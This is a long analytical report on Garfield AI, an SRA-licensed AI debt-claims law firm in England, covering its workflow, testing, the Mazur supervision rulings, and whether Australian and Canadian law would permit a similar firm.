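As the founders explained in the American Arbitration Association interview, Garfield's expert system controls what can happen at each stage of a claim, and its language models work within those limits. Long called the expert system "a codified version" of Young's brain. Legal Futures described the stages of a claim.

Suppose a limited company owes a web designer £3,200 and has ignored her invoice. She uploads the invoice and the contract, or imports the invoice from her accounting software. Language models extract the facts a claim needs, such as the parties' names, the amount and the due date.

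Garfield then shows her how it has interpreted the information. For example, it might show that it has treated a company number on the invoice as hers. If the number belongs to the customer, she can correct the mistake before it appears in a letter or claim form.

The next checks use ordinary program code, not a language model. The code compares £3,200 with the £10,000 limit and lets the claim continue. It also checks the limitation period, the time the law allows for starting a claim, which is normally six years for a simple contract debt. These rules always give the same answer for the same facts, but they depend on the model extracting those facts correctly. If the model read the amount as £32,000, the code would wrongly reject the claim for exceeding the limit. The designer's review is meant to catch such errors.

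Garfield also looks up the customer at Companies House, Britain's official company register. It retrieves the latest accounts and gives a view on whether the company is solvent, since winning a judgment against a business with no money would only add to the designer's losses.

She can now choose a polite reminder or a formal letter before claim. Garfield asks for any missing information, drafts the letter and sends it once she has approved the facts. The letter states that it comes from an AI service. If the customer replies that the website was late, Garfield asks the designer about the delay and drafts a response. Several language models then work in parallel, each determining how her answer should change a different part of the claim.

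If the customer still does not pay, Garfield can send the claim form to the County Court through a direct data connection. The next step depends on the customer:

- If the customer pays, the claim ends.
- If the customer does not respond, Garfield applies for default judgment.
- If the customer admits the debt but wants more time, Garfield helps the designer deal with that request.
- If the customer defends the claim, Garfield prepares her for compulsory telephone mediation and, if that fails, for trial.

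For a trial, the software can also produce a skeleton argument, a short written outline of the case for the judge. The designer approves each step. The firm's stated practice before Taquidir's trial was to have a lawyer check documents written by language models.

### Testing the drafts

Long said that building the product took perhaps 30–40% of the team's time and that most of the rest went into testing it. In some tests, the team gives the program a known input and compares the result with the expected output. In others, a language model plays a user with or without a small debt to collect, and the team checks whether Garfield classifies the case correctly and where it gets stuck.

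Simulated users let the firm test many unusual routes through a claim before real clients encounter them. They are less useful for finding mistakes that language models share. If the model playing the user and the model reading the answers both miss a missing contract term, the test may pass. Simulated users also cannot show how a tired or anxious person will respond when asked to approve a legal document on screen.

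In a small public test of document quality for a Channel 4 documentary, Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared a claim form and particulars for a builder who was owed £4,500. Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* reports that the trainee took four hours, at a cost of £1,080 including tax, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and charged £120.

The trainee's supervisor judged the two sets without knowing who had written them and chose the trainee's because they contained more information. She called Garfield's version "a good attempt" but thought a judge would have to ask quite a few questions. The builder said he would choose Garfield on price. Both views are reasonable. The test covered only one case, and the supervisor may have favoured the drafting style she teaches. Still, the weakness she found was missing information, the kind of fault a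 client is least likely to catch when approving a document.

### What *Mazur* means for supervised software

Little more than four months after the SRA announced its approval, a High Court ruling made the legal basis for delegating litigation work look much less secure. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2025), the court held that unauthorised employees could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. Many firms relied on such employees. Lawyers asked whether software could do the work if an experienced but unauthorised person could not do it under supervision.

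The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body in England and Wales, asked the SRA for urgent advice on how Mazur affects AI. It was concerned about AI making key decisions that would count as conducting litigation if a person made them, according to Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur on AI*.

Young argued that the ruling did not affect Garfield. He wrote that software is not a "person" under the Act and so cannot conduct litigation. He added that a qualified solicitor checked each document before it went out, and that he would hire more solicitors if he could no longer handle the volume alone.

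His first point explains why nobody could prosecute the software, but it does not establish that a solicitor is in control. The Court of Appeal made control the central issue on 31 March 2026, when it overturned the High Court's interpretation of the statutory phrase. It held that "conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, while "carry on" refers to directing and controlling those tasks and being responsible for them. An unauthorised employee may therefore perform any of the tasks for a solicitor, and it is the solicitor who carries on the litigation, provided that the supervision is real.

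The court accepted that the right level of supervision varies. Some work needs approval in advance, while regular meetings and sample checks may be enough for routine work. This helps Young's plan to move from reading every document to sampling, although the case concerned human employees and the court did not rule on AI.

The court also took a narrow view of which tasks the Act reserves. Issuing a claim form is plainly reserved, and so is formally serving a statement of case. The parties broadly agreed that letters before a claim, correspondence with the opponent, gathering evidence and instructing a barrister were unlikely to be. Because nobody argued otherwise, this list is persuasive but not a firm ruling. If it is right, most of the hours in Taquidir's case probably went into tasks that the Act does not reserve.

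Young drew too broad a conclusion from this distinction when he said that much of Garfield's work fell outside "the regulatory framework in any event". A business without an SRA licence may be able to send letters before claim without a solicitor's supervision. But Garfield has a licence, and the SRA's *Effective supervision* guidance, revised in June 2026, covers all the legal services a regulated firm provides, so a careless £7.50 letter could still breach the professional rules.

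The SRA's supervision guidance grew from nine pages to 24 after the appeal, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*, but only two paragraphs deal with AI. They require "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement" of AI-assisted work, and an authorised individual must keep ultimate responsibility for it. The SRA does not define "appropriate" or require a lawyer to read every document.

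Garfield's expert system fits the general guidance fairly well. The SRA accepts that a solicitor can direct work through a standard process, as long as unusual matters go to the supervisor. Rules that Young wrote into the software can serve as instructions given in advance. One of the SRA's fictional case studies shows the danger of this approach. A firm that handles property transfers keeps using a template after the underlying leases have changed. Nobody samples the work properly, the error continues for more than five years, and the firm pays a £15,000 fine. Software could repeat such a mistake much faster than the six paralegals in the example.

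Rules about sampling are harder to apply to text from a language model. The SRA allows a small sample of low-risk, standardised work, but it expects closer checking of work that requires judgement. A payment reminder belongs in the first group, but a witness statement about a disputed conversation does not. The guidance also advises supervisors to include work that the employee has not asked them to check, which for Garfield would mean reading some documents that the system had not flagged.

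Based on Young's figures, close reading of contested cases may be affordable. He said that 70–80% of letters before claim led to payment or some other resolution, and that only about 2–5% of cases were defended. If the 2–5% applies to claims issued in court, 1,000 letters would lead to at most 300 claims and about 15 defended ones. Even if several times as many claims were defended, a lawyer could read those files in full and sample the rest. It is less clear whether a fee of about £400 would cover that reading.

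Writing in the Law Gazette, Akber Datoo, a member of the Law Society's council, asked when an AI system stops being a lawyer's tool and starts to determine the litigation. He thinks *Mazur* leaves this harder question unanswered. A solicitor's name may be on the file while the system chooses the next step, writes the pleading and triggers its filing. If the solicitor's review is only nominal, Datoo argues, she may be acting like a fuse, absorbing the blame for a process she does not control.

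For Garfield, the answer depends on facts that are not public. Young helped write the code and designed its legal rules, so he is better placed than most solicitors to understand and challenge the output. A successor who had not built the system would need enough training, time and authority to do the same. The Court of Appeal's decision makes supervised software easier to defend in England, but no court has yet decided how much supervision it needs.

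### Whether Garfield is still the only one

Owens wrote in June 2026 that Garfield was the only AI-only firm with an English licence, while Proctor reported that several others had followed. They disagree largely because they count different firms as AI firms.

LawFairy, which the SRA authorised in February 2026, is the clearest example. It began with immigration law. Its rule engine, coded by lawyers, compares a user's circumstances with the requirements for a visa, settlement or citizenship, then produces an eligibility report and a list of the evidence needed. A single report costs £149. Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* explains that the same facts produce the same result every time. For that reason, LawFairy's founder, Raj Panasar, argues that the system does not need ongoing supervision once it has been tested.

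Panasar told Legal Futures that he preferred not to call this AI. In an interview for Artificial Lawyer's *LawFairy ‘Technology-Only Law Firm’ Gets Regulatory Approval*, however, the company described it as "deterministic (or symbolic) AI". Thomas also called LawFairy a firm that works entirely through AI. The SRA's later warning notice to the profession, *Misuse of AI* (2026), defines AI more narrowly, as technology that can produce outputs nobody has explicitly programmed in advance. That definition covers Garfield's language models but not LawFairy's rule engine. Owens was therefore wrong if the claim covered every technology-only firm, but had a reasonable case if it covered only firms built on generative AI.

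Fixed rules avoid invented text, but Sönke Lund of the International Bar Association warned in Thomas's article that a system using them may fail to notice when a case involves an exception or a matter of discretion. LawFairy flags such cases for human input. Rose (2026) reported in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* that LawFairy had completed its first consumer case, a visa for a Swiss national, by November.

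Several newer firms also describe themselves as built around AI, but they rely more on people or have a different regulator.

| Firm | Work | Role of technology | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garfield | Small debt claims | Expert system and language models | SRA |
| LawFairy | Immigration eligibility | Fixed rules | SRA |
| Conclusive Legal | Fixed-price litigation and document reviews | AI-powered but "human first" | SRA |
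| Keith | Home sales and purchases | AI agents expected to automate about 80% of the process | Planned: Council for Licensed Conveyancers |
| Farringdon | Home sales and purchases | AI-powered | Council for Licensed Conveyancers |

Conclusive Legal is the closest to Garfield's field. It opened on 24 November 2026, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026). Its "human first" description suggests that lawyers use AI to serve clients rather than leaving the service largely automated.

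The other two firms handle conveyancing. Artificial Lawyer's *AI-First ‘Keith’ Bags £2m For Property Work* (2026) reported that Keith intended to seek regulation from the specialist conveyancing body instead of the SRA. One of Keith's founders explained in Legal Futures' *Meet Keith* that people would at first keep control of critical steps such as transferring money. A property-technology founder set up Farringdon, which already had the specialist body's approval when Today's Conveyancer published *Legal-technology founder launches AI powered conveyancing firm*.

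Other businesses operate without a legal regulator. In early December, the British government promoted four companies that use AI to improve access to justice, and three of them were unregulated (Rose, 2026, *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI*). Unregulated companies can exist because English law reserves so few activities.

By early December 2026, Garfield appeared to be the only SRA-authorised firm that relied mainly on generative AI to prepare court claims for the public. This is uncertain because firms choose their own labels and the SRA categorises licences by legal activity rather than software. Garfield is no longer England's only technology-led or AI-native law firm.

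### SRA policy since the approval

The SRA has not created separate rules for AI firms. Its latest statement on AI, the warning notice of 17 August 2026, applies to everyone it regulates. The notice followed 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, a figure given by the Law Gazette. The reports concerned false citations, poor supervision and breaches of confidentiality, and there is no indication that any involved Garfield.

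The SRA repeated in the notice that AI has no legal personality and that solicitors remain accountable for its output. It gave more detailed expectations on confidentiality than when it announced Garfield's approval. Firms should put client information into an AI system only if suitable contractual, technical and organisational protections are in place. They should also ensure that outsiders cannot see the data and that nobody trains a model on it without explicit authorisation.

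The SRA asked for "a proportionate, risk-based approach" to checking, which leaves room for sampling. But it also reminded solicitors of a 2025 High Court decision requiring lawyers to verify all content in their legal submissions. A firm that sent unread drafts to court would find it hard to reconcile the two. Judges are separately considering whether lawyers' use of AI needs new court rules.

The SRA is still encouraging new firms. It has a role in the government's advisory AI Growth Lab, which opened for applications in August 2026 (SRA, *Latest news releases and statements*, 2026). The lab helps developers understand existing regulation and, unlike some regulatory sandboxes, does not appear to relax the rules. In June 2026, the Legal Services Board, which oversees the SRA and the other legal regulators, published its own AI plan. The board promised better coordination and clearer expectations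 and asked the government for more support (Dino, *UK Legal Services Board unveils AI plan for 2026-27*, 2026).

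## Whether Australian law would allow such a firm

Australian law would probably allow a firm like Garfield AI to open, and no regulator would have to approve its software first. The SRA took eight months to license Garfield, but an Australian company generally only has to tell the regulator that it intends to practise law, as long as a suitably licensed lawyer is in charge. That lawyer's duties are the bigger obstacle, because they may require more checking than a firm can afford when it charges a few dollars for a letter.

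### Who regulates Australian lawyers

Lawyers in Australia answer to state and territory regulators. New South Wales, Victoria and Western Australia share one statute, the Legal Profession Uniform Law, but each has its own regulator: the Law Society of New South Wales, the Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner, and the Legal Practice Board of Western Australia. The other states and the two mainland territories have their own Acts. In Queensland, the Queensland Law Society licenses solicitors, and the Legal Services Commission handles complaints and prosecutions.

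The Law Council of Australia coordinates the profession nationally, but Australasian Lawyer noted that the council does not authorise legal entities. Its approval of an AI firm would have no legal effect.

An individual lawyer's licence, called a practising certificate, is valid throughout Australia, but a company has more paperwork. The Queensland Law Society's *Practice support resources* lists different notice forms for Queensland and New South Wales and reminds lawyers to notify the professional body in each place they plan to practise. An online firm with customers nationwide would therefore deal with several regulators, though Queensland and the Uniform Law states use versions of the same solicitors' conduct rules.

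### Notice instead of approval

The Uniform Law bans any entity from legal practice unless it is "qualified". An incorporated legal practice, the Australian term for a company that provides legal services under a responsible lawyer, is qualified. The definition in the Government of Western Australia's *Legal Profession Uniform Law (WA)* requires such a company to have given notice, still in effect, that it intends to practise. The company must also do more than in-house legal work and tasks that do not legally require a lawyer. The definition does not mention approval by a regulator.

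The company must give notice at least 14 days before it starts. LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, calls this a strict statutory obligation and lists bad timing among the most common mistakes founders make.

Queensland's Legal Profession Act 2007 is more explicit. Any corporation is eligible unless another law prohibits it, and the company does not need a practising certificate. It must notify the Queensland Law Society before it starts, using a two-page form, *QLS Form 23 (LPA)*. The section requiring notice sets no waiting period. A company that fails to give notice commits an offence and cannot keep its fees.

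Australasian Lawyer correctly says that no state or territory regulator "has moved to approve an AI-only practice", but this doesn't show that regulators have considered the idea and hesitated, because they do not approve a law firm's methods before it opens. In England, a firm could not lawfully run Garfield's business without the SRA's approval.

Astris Law's *Could an AI Law Firm Launch in Australia?* (2026), a Brisbane firm's marketing article, shows the same confusion. Astris correctly points out that Australia allowed non-lawyers to own law firms before England did. But it describes a race to win the first "Garfield style authorisation", although neither the Uniform Law nor the Queensland Act provides for one. A cautious founder might still ask a regulator for an opinion on the product before opening, since the regulator could investigate the firm later.

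### The lawyer in charge

In the Uniform Law states, regulators vet the lawyers who run incorporated legal practices. Each practice needs at least one authorised principal, according to the Victorian Legal Services Board + Commissioner's *Incorporated legal practices and Uniform Law*. An authorised principal is a lawyer whose practising certificate allows them to run a practice and supervise others. The regulator must refuse a certificate to anyone it considers unfit, with narrow exceptions. New solicitors must also work under supervision for 18 months or two years, depending on their training, so a technology company could not put a recent graduate in charge.

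Philip Young's English qualification would not allow him to fill the post either. Foreign lawyers may practise foreign law in Australia, with registration or for short periods without it, but an Australian debt claim falls under Australian law. Garfield would need a local lawyer and probably a local company, since the Uniform Law limits incorporated legal practices to Australian companies and other corporations allowed by the rules or the national Legal Services Council.

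Each principal must ensure that the firm takes reasonable steps to provide legal services in line with professional obligations. Queensland calls the equivalent person a legal practitioner director and requires them to put "appropriate management systems" in place. These duties fit an automated firm well because they cover the whole service, whether a person or software produces it. The conduct rule on supervision fits less well because it requires solicitors to supervise the other solicitors and employees working on a matter, and software is not a solicitor or an employee.

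Queensland also requires a company that has gone seven days without its director to stop providing legal services until it finds a replacement or the law society appoints someone. A firm that depended on one founder-solicitor, as Garfield did at first, would need a second lawyer ready to take over. Non-lawyers may own the company, but anyone who tries to induce its lawyers to breach their duties commits an offence, so an investor could not lawfully press the director to save money by cutting the checking below the professional standard.

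| | England | NSW, Victoria and Western Australia | Queensland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company opens | SRA authorisation | 14 days' notice | Notice |
| Lawyer in charge | Compliance officer for legal practice | Authorised principal | Legal practitioner director |
| Insurance | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Main controls after opening | SRA supervision and discipline | Audits, discipline and possible disqualification of the firm | Audits, discipline and a possible Supreme Court ban |

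Australian regulators therefore control firms mostly after they open. In Queensland, the society or the commission may audit a firm without a complaint, including how it manages and supervises its legal work. If the supervision is unsatisfactory, either body can ask the Supreme Court to ban the company. The Uniform Law also lets regulators attach conditions to a lawyer's certificate if the conditions are "reasonable and relevant" and of a permitted kind. A regulator might use this power to make the principal of an AI firm report error rates, but nobody appears to have tested this use.

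### Insurance and client money

Australian law firms, like English ones, must have professional indemnity insurance. The Queensland Law Society's *Guidance Statement No. 38* (2024) advises firms to check with their insurer that the policy covers their intended AI use. Because a firm need only notify regulators, an insurer could be the first outsider to ask how its software works. If the insurer refused cover, the firm could not operate.

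Australian firms must also keep clients' money in a trust account, which outside examiners inspect. Each practising certificate states whether its holder may receive such money. A debt recovery firm could avoid much of this work by having debtors pay the client directly. But fees that a client pays in advance generally count as trust money too, so a company selling prepaid packages of letters and claim forms might need a trust account even if it never handled a debtor's payment. Charging for each document on delivery would be simpler.

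### Testing *Proctor*'s answer for Queensland

QLS Proctor says there is "no theoretical limit" on automation in a properly supervised practice, but that "Queensland is not ready for robo-lawyers". It bases its doubts about supplying claims without human review on three duties in the solicitors' conduct rules.

First, a solicitor must deliver legal services competently and diligently. A claim that leaves out an essential fact is poor work even if every sentence in it is true.

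The duty of independence is harder for an automated firm to meet. Once a matter is before a court, a solicitor must exercise independent judgement about the case and may not act as the client's mere mouthpiece. Garfield requires clients to approve every step, which helps with checking facts but cannot satisfy this duty. For example, a client's approval would not make it proper to allege fraud because a customer paid late.

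The third duty is candour. Solicitors must not deceive or recklessly mislead a court. An honest mistake in a document that a lawyer has read carefully is unlikely to breach this rule, but filing unread documents while knowing that some will contain false statements is much more likely to.

*Proctor* also mentions a Queensland court direction on the accuracy of citations. The direction does not cover pleadings, the documents in which each side sets out its case, but *Proctor* treats it as a restatement of solicitors' existing duties. Anyone who signs or presents work to a court accepts responsibility for it.

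The society's AI guidance mostly supports this reading. The original May 2024 text, which the society updated that October, advises solicitors to check "each piece of discrete work" produced by AI "or any other production method". The checker must know enough about the law and the matter to detect errors. The director is also responsible for exercising professional judgement before the firm makes allegations or uses the court's processes. Filing any claim involves both, so software that filed claims as soon as the client clicked "approve" would be hard to reconcile with the guidance.

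The guidance is more flexible about how thorough a check must be. Solicitors need not redo all the work by hand, and how much supervision is needed depends on the complexity of the task, how long the tool has been in use and whether its makers trained it for that task. The society expects very close supervision at first and regular auditing afterwards. Young planned a similar progression, from reading everything to sampling. But in Queensland the society assumes that someone checks every item in addition to the audits, whereas the SRA accepts small samples of routine work.

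The society also warns that software updates can make results worse. If a firm rents its language model from another company and that company replaces the model, a low error rate over the previous 5,000 letters gives the director little evidence about the next one, so the period of close supervision would have to begin again.

*Proctor* goes further than the guidance on one point, calling for the review to happen before the client receives the draft. The guidance requires a check but does not require that order. A firm could reasonably let the client correct names, dates and amounts first, then have a lawyer read the corrected version before it went to court. For a debt claim, this order might even be better, since the lawyer would have the right facts.

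Garfield's stated practice before Taquidir's trial would satisfy much of this for documents written by language models. But the words "any other production method" also cover standard letters that an expert system fills in from a template, and Young's assurance did not cover those.

Garfield's prices would leave little money for a lawyer to check those letters. At the exchange rate Robbie used for the £400 fee, a £7.50 letter before claim costs about A$14 and a £2 reminder less than A$4. A lawyer who spent three minutes on each document could check 20 an hour, bringing in about A$280 for letters before claim or A$75 for reminders. That would have to cover the lawyer's salary, software, insurance and marketing. Checking the letters before claim looks feasible, but checking the reminders does not, unless a glance is enough or the contested cases subsidise them.

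The guidance has no statutory force, and departing from it is not automatically misconduct. But it says solicitors who follow it may find it easier to account for their actions if someone complains. A director who checked only a sample of reminders could defend that choice with good records of the system's accuracy, but it would be much harder to defend checking only a sample of particulars of claim.

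The exception in *Proctor* is the self-service limited retainer, under which the firm agrees to do only part of the job. A freelancer might pay for software that organises her invoices and fills in a form, then check, sign and file the form herself, so she would be running her own case. The firm would still owe her competent work on the part it had agreed to do, but the society's guidance doesn't explain how its checking requirement applies to that part.

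This arrangement would suit an undisputed invoice. In a case like Taquidir's, it would leave the client without help when she most needed it. A Queensland firm that did everything Garfield did for her would be conducting the case, and a lawyer would still need to review the documents even if the agreement were called "limited".

### What the regulators expect of lawyers who use AI

The three Uniform Law regulators issued a joint position in December 2024, the *Statement on the use of AI in Australian legal practice* (Victorian Legal Services Board + Commissioner, 2024). It warns that no tool based on current language models can be free of hallucinations. A lawyer who drafts a document with AI must know enough to "personally verify" its contents and must ensure they are correct.

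"Personally verify" is stricter than anything the SRA has published about routine work. Read literally, it rules out checking only a sample of the documents that a language model writes. No solicitor can know whether a conversation in a bar took place, so a sensible reading is that the lawyer must compare the draft with the client's account and the supporting documents, and ask about anything that does not fit.

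The regulators use softer language about which tasks to give to AI. They say lawyers "should also consider" limiting it to lower-risk work that is easier to verify, such as drafting a polite email, and avoiding it for higher-risk tasks, such as analysing an unfamiliar legal concept or making executive decisions. A payment reminder resembles the polite email. Deciding whether to sue looks more like an executive decision, though Garfield leaves that choice to the client and fixed rules control the available steps. A witness statement falls between the two, and courts have their own rules about AI-drafted evidence.

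The regulators also recommend that firms have a written policy on how they review AI-generated documents before finalising them, and encourage firms to show it to clients on request. Garfield has not published this information. An Australian firm like Garfield that followed the recommendation would have to tell customers whether a lawyer would read their claims.

The joint statement is two years old, and its description of AI tools as unable to "reason, understand, or advise" reflects the models of 2024, but the duties to verify and supervise do not depend on that description. The regulators promised regular reviews, and the Victorian Legal Services Board + Commissioner repeated the promise on its page for the *Statement on the use of artificial intelligence in Australian legal practice*. Other bodies have built on the statement, including the ACT Law Society (2025), which covers the Canberra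 region and based its own guidance on it.

New South Wales has the most recent general guide of the three. The Law Society of NSW's *A solicitor's guide to responsible use of artificial intelligence*, updated in January 2026, covers the rules on competence, confidentiality, independence, candour and supervision. It advises solicitors to ask whether generative AI suits the legal service at all before adopting a tool. The Queensland Law Society's *Artificial intelligence* page lists the October 2024 update as its latest guidance statement, with a joint checklist for choosing AI tools added in February 2026. Professional bodies from every state and territory except New South Wales took part in the checklist.

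The joint statement and the Queensland guidance are for lawyers who use AI to help with their work. Neither addresses a firm whose customers mostly deal with the software and may never speak to a lawyer. The same duties apply to such a firm, but its director would have to work out how to meet them at a scale the regulators did not discuss.

The Queensland guidance is more favourable on pricing. A firm that bills by the hour can charge only for time spent, so any saving from AI goes to the client. The society suggests that fixed or mixed fees may suit AI-heavy work better, as long as they are fair and reasonable. Garfield's flat fees would be consistent with this approach.

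### Selling the software without a law firm

A company might try to avoid these duties by selling the software without becoming a law practice. English law leaves considerable room for that because it reserves only six activities. The Australian ban is wider because the Uniform Law defines engaging in legal practice to include "practise law or provide legal services", and it applies to companies as well as people. Young's argument that software is not a "person" would not help the seller, because the defendant would be the company providing the service.

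The definition is circular, so the courts have had to decide what it covers. In *Cornall v Nagle*, a leading 1995 Victorian decision under an earlier Act, the judge counted work that the public needs trained lawyers to do as legal practice, and put giving legal advice for reward at or near its centre. Sending a customer a reminder is plainly different, and debt collectors routinely do it without being law firms.

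Under the Act, a Queensland real estate agent who fills in the blanks in a standard property contract is not engaging in legal practice merely by doing so. The agent may also insert a clause that a lawyer drafted for another transaction, but this protection does not cover giving legal advice about the contract. Parliament evidently thought form-filling was close enough to legal practice to need an express exception, and the section has no matching exception for debt claims.

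By analogy, a program that copied a user's name and invoice total into a standard letter would be fairly safe if it gave no advice. The risk would rise sharply if it read the contract, worked out which terms the customer had broken and drafted particulars of claim. A program that also analysed a counterclaim and told the user how to answer it would very probably be providing legal services. A disclaimer that the output was "not legal advice" would not decide the question, because a court would look at what the program did.

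Advertising is a separate legal problem. An unqualified company may not state or imply that it is entitled to practise law, and using the title "lawyer" in connection with a company creates a presumption that someone has claimed that entitlement. Young called Garfield "an AI lawyer" when he announced the win. An unlicensed Australian seller who used that phrase would risk prosecution.

The penalties are serious for a business that depends on many small fees. An individual who practises law unlawfully can be imprisoned for up to two years, and customers can recover what they paid. The Uniform Law allows its rules to exempt a class of entities from the ban, which could provide a legal basis for a trial of unlicensed software. This would require a change to the rules, and a letter of support from a regulator would not be enough.

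The known enforcement cases concern people, and no Australian regulator appears to have prosecuted the seller of a generative AI product for unauthorised legal practice. In July 2020, the Legal Services Commission (2020) announced its first successful prosecution of a company, which had presented itself as a provider of legal services without notifying the Queensland Law Society. Its two directors had no legal qualifications. In *LSC v Beames* (2012), an earlier decision on the Commission's case list, the Supreme Court granted an injunction against a man who called himself a lawyer when witnessing documents, although he was no longer on the roll of solicitors. Both cases show that Queensland takes false claims to be a lawyer seriously, but neither establishes when helpful software becomes legal practice.

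### AI-based practices in Australia so far

Australia had a business called the Law Firm Without Lawyers about eight and a half years before Taquidir's trial. *Law firm without lawyers opens its doors* (Musgrave, 2017) reports that the Adelaide tax lawyer Adrian Cartland opened it in a shopping centre in the Darwin area. The office had a library of law books and a computer in place of a lawyer. Customers used Cartland's AI system, Ailira, to make a will or get information about business structures and protecting their assets.

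The name was an exaggeration, as were the later headlines about Garfield. Customers who needed support could click a button to reach a member of Cartland's Adelaide law firm. The shop also began with wills and business documents, which rarely involve an opponent and do not start court proceedings. The shop is therefore a precedent for selling automated legal documents to the Australian public, but not for running disputed claims.

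The nearest recent example is Faculti Lawyers, which the large firm Thomson Geer launched on 25 May 2026 when it shortened its own name to Thomsons. Faculti is an incorporated legal practice built around its own AI platform, Fai, and handles large volumes of routine legal work for institutional clients. Adrian Tembel, Thomsons' chief executive partner, said the aim "is not to remove lawyers from the process" (Robbie, 2026, *Thomson Geer rebrands as Thomsons, launches 'spin-out' firm*).

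Faculti shows that an Australian law firm can be built around AI within the existing rules. But its clients are institutions with a continuous flow of legal work, which can negotiate how much human review they want and have staff who can spot a bad document. A freelancer using Garfield to chase one invoice has neither advantage.

By early December 2026, no Australian firm appeared to offer the public a service like Garfield's, and nobody had announced plans for one. But a solicitor who already held a principal's certificate could form a company, arrange insurance, send in the notice and open two weeks later. The regulator might first learn how the software worked from an audit, a complaint or the press.

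## Whether Canadian law would allow such a firm

Garfield AI could not get an ordinary licence in Ontario, British Columbia or Alberta with its present owners, because these provinces generally let only licensed legal professionals own a law firm. A Canadian lawyer who owned the whole business could probably offer a similar service if they checked what the software wrote. A company with outside investors would need a place in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets a new service operate under supervision with some rules relaxed. Ontario's sandbox has admitted a service built on language models, but that service handles home purchases, not lawsuits.

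### Fourteen regulators

Each Canadian province and territory has a law society that licenses its lawyers, and Quebec has a second regulator for notaries, which makes 14 regulators in all. Lawyers can often work across provincial borders, but a company selling an online service nationwide would have to satisfy each regulator separately.

The law societies mainly license individuals. A corporation also needs permission to practise, called a certificate of authorization in Ontario and a permit in British Columbia, but whether it gets permission depends largely on the licensed people who own and run it. The SRA, by contrast, examined Garfield's product and the product's risks as well as the firm's people.

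Ontario licenses paralegals as well as lawyers, and the Department of Justice Canada's *Canadian Regulatory Frameworks* describes the province as less "lawyer-centric" than most. The Slaw column *The Bencher From Amazon* (2018) explains that the law society regulated only lawyers until 2006, when the legislature extended the law society's authority to a broad new category called "providing legal services", without mentioning paralegals. Paralegals can represent clients in Ontario's Small Claims Court, so the person in charge of an Ontario version of Garfield would not have to be a lawyer.

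### Who may own the firm

Canada has no ordinary equivalent of the English licence that allows Garfield to have a non-lawyer co-founder, Daniel Long, and outside investors. The Law Society of Alberta says non-lawyers cannot own law firms outside its sandbox.

In Ontario, licensed lawyers or paralegals must own all the shares in a professional corporation, the type of company through which they may practise. In British Columbia, practising lawyers or their law corporations must hold all the voting shares, though relatives may hold non-voting ones. Both provinces allow some partnerships between lawyers and other professionals, but the lawyers must keep control, and passive investors do not qualify. Under these rules, Long could write the software for a salary, but the investors could not buy a stake in the firm.

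These ownership rules are unrelated to AI. A week before the Garfield article, Owens described the same barrier in Canadian Lawyer's *This insurance company is buying British law firms* (2026). The claims-management company Gallagher Bassett had bought three British law firms since 2017 and built a legal team of about 180 people. Its parent group has about 40 locations in Canada, but a "regulatory wall" blocks the same model there. Owens predicted that this barrier would not last forever. Ownership reform may therefore affect when a firm like Garfield reaches Canada more than the quality of its software does.

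A founder could work around the rule by splitting the business in two. A lawyer would own the firm, deal with clients and answer for the work, and a separate technology company with outside investors would rent it the software. A flat subscription would be safer than a percentage of each client's payment, because Canadian conduct rules restrict lawyers from sharing fees with non-lawyers. The investors would have no control over the law firm, which might make it harder to raise money.

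### When selling software becomes legal practice

Ontario's *Law Society Act* (1990) would make it hard for a company to instead sell the software directly to the public and argue that it was not providing legal services. Under the Act, a person provides legal services by engaging in "conduct that involves the application of legal principles and legal judgment" to someone's circumstances or objectives. Some activities count automatically, including selecting, drafting, completing or revising a document for use in a court case on someone's behalf. Deciding which documents to file, or when and how to file them, counts as representing that person in the case.

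The Government of British Columbia's *Legal Profession Act* (1998) defines the practice of law to include giving legal advice and "drawing, revising or settling" a document for use in a proceeding. Offering to do either also counts. A separate provision bars anyone without authority from starting a court case. Applied to the stages of a Garfield claim, the two Acts would probably treat an unlicensed company that charged a fee as follows:

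| Step | Ontario | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Polite payment reminder | Probably not a legal service | Probably not legal practice |
| Letter before claim based on an analysis of the contract | Probably a legal service | Probably legal advice |
| Particulars of claim or witness statement | Legal service | Legal practice |
| Choosing the next document to file | Representation in the case | Probably legal advice |
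| Starting the claim in the company's own name as representative | Representation in the case | Prohibited without authority |
| Agreeing to supply a lawyer for the hearing | Not on the Act's list | Legal practice |

These definitions are much wider than England's list of reserved activities, which leaves out most legal advice and probably letters before a claim. In Ontario and British Columbia, a company could need authority well before any claim reached a court.

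The seller's best defence would be that the user ran the case and the software was only a tool. Both provinces let individuals act for themselves, and Ontario also lets a company's employees and officers prepare the company's own documents. Those exceptions clearly protect the user, but whether they protect the seller depends on how much the program does. A program that puts the user's answers in the right boxes resembles a printed form from a stationer. Garfield's software also interprets the contract and the user's answers, so the comparison is much weaker.

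British Columbia has a further exception for non-lawyers who expect no payment or other reward, direct or indirect, from the person they help. A free chatbot might qualify, but Garfield charges for each document. Even a free service could not start the claim for the user, because the ban on starting court cases has no matching exception.

The Law Society of Ontario describes direct-to-consumer legal technology services as "breaking the rules" and says its sandbox lets legal professionals develop such services "without fear of reprisal". The mention of reprisal suggests that even a lawyer may need the sandbox to sell a largely automated service. A lawyer who reads each document before it goes out faces less regulatory risk, because the lawyer is then clearly providing the service.

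A court might disagree with the regulator. Slaw recounts that, many years before the 2006 reform, Ontario's Court of Appeal held that paralegal agents were not engaged in unauthorised practice. But the legislature has since adopted the broad definition, which makes a similar result less likely for software. The Act also creates offences and allows orders prohibiting further breaches, so a company that took the question to court and lost could have to stop trading in the province.

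### Ontario's Access to Innovation programme

Three provincial sandboxes could in principle give Garfield another way to operate in Canada, but they offer different kinds of permission, and one has stopped considering applications.

| | Ontario | British Columbia | Alberta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened or approved | October 2021 | November 2020 | October 2021 |
| Permission | Time-limited approval, with a permit possible later | Promise not to prosecute | Agreement with the law society |
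| Published numbers | Eight providers listed in November 2025 | 32 proposals by March 2021 | 25 applications and four approvals in one year |
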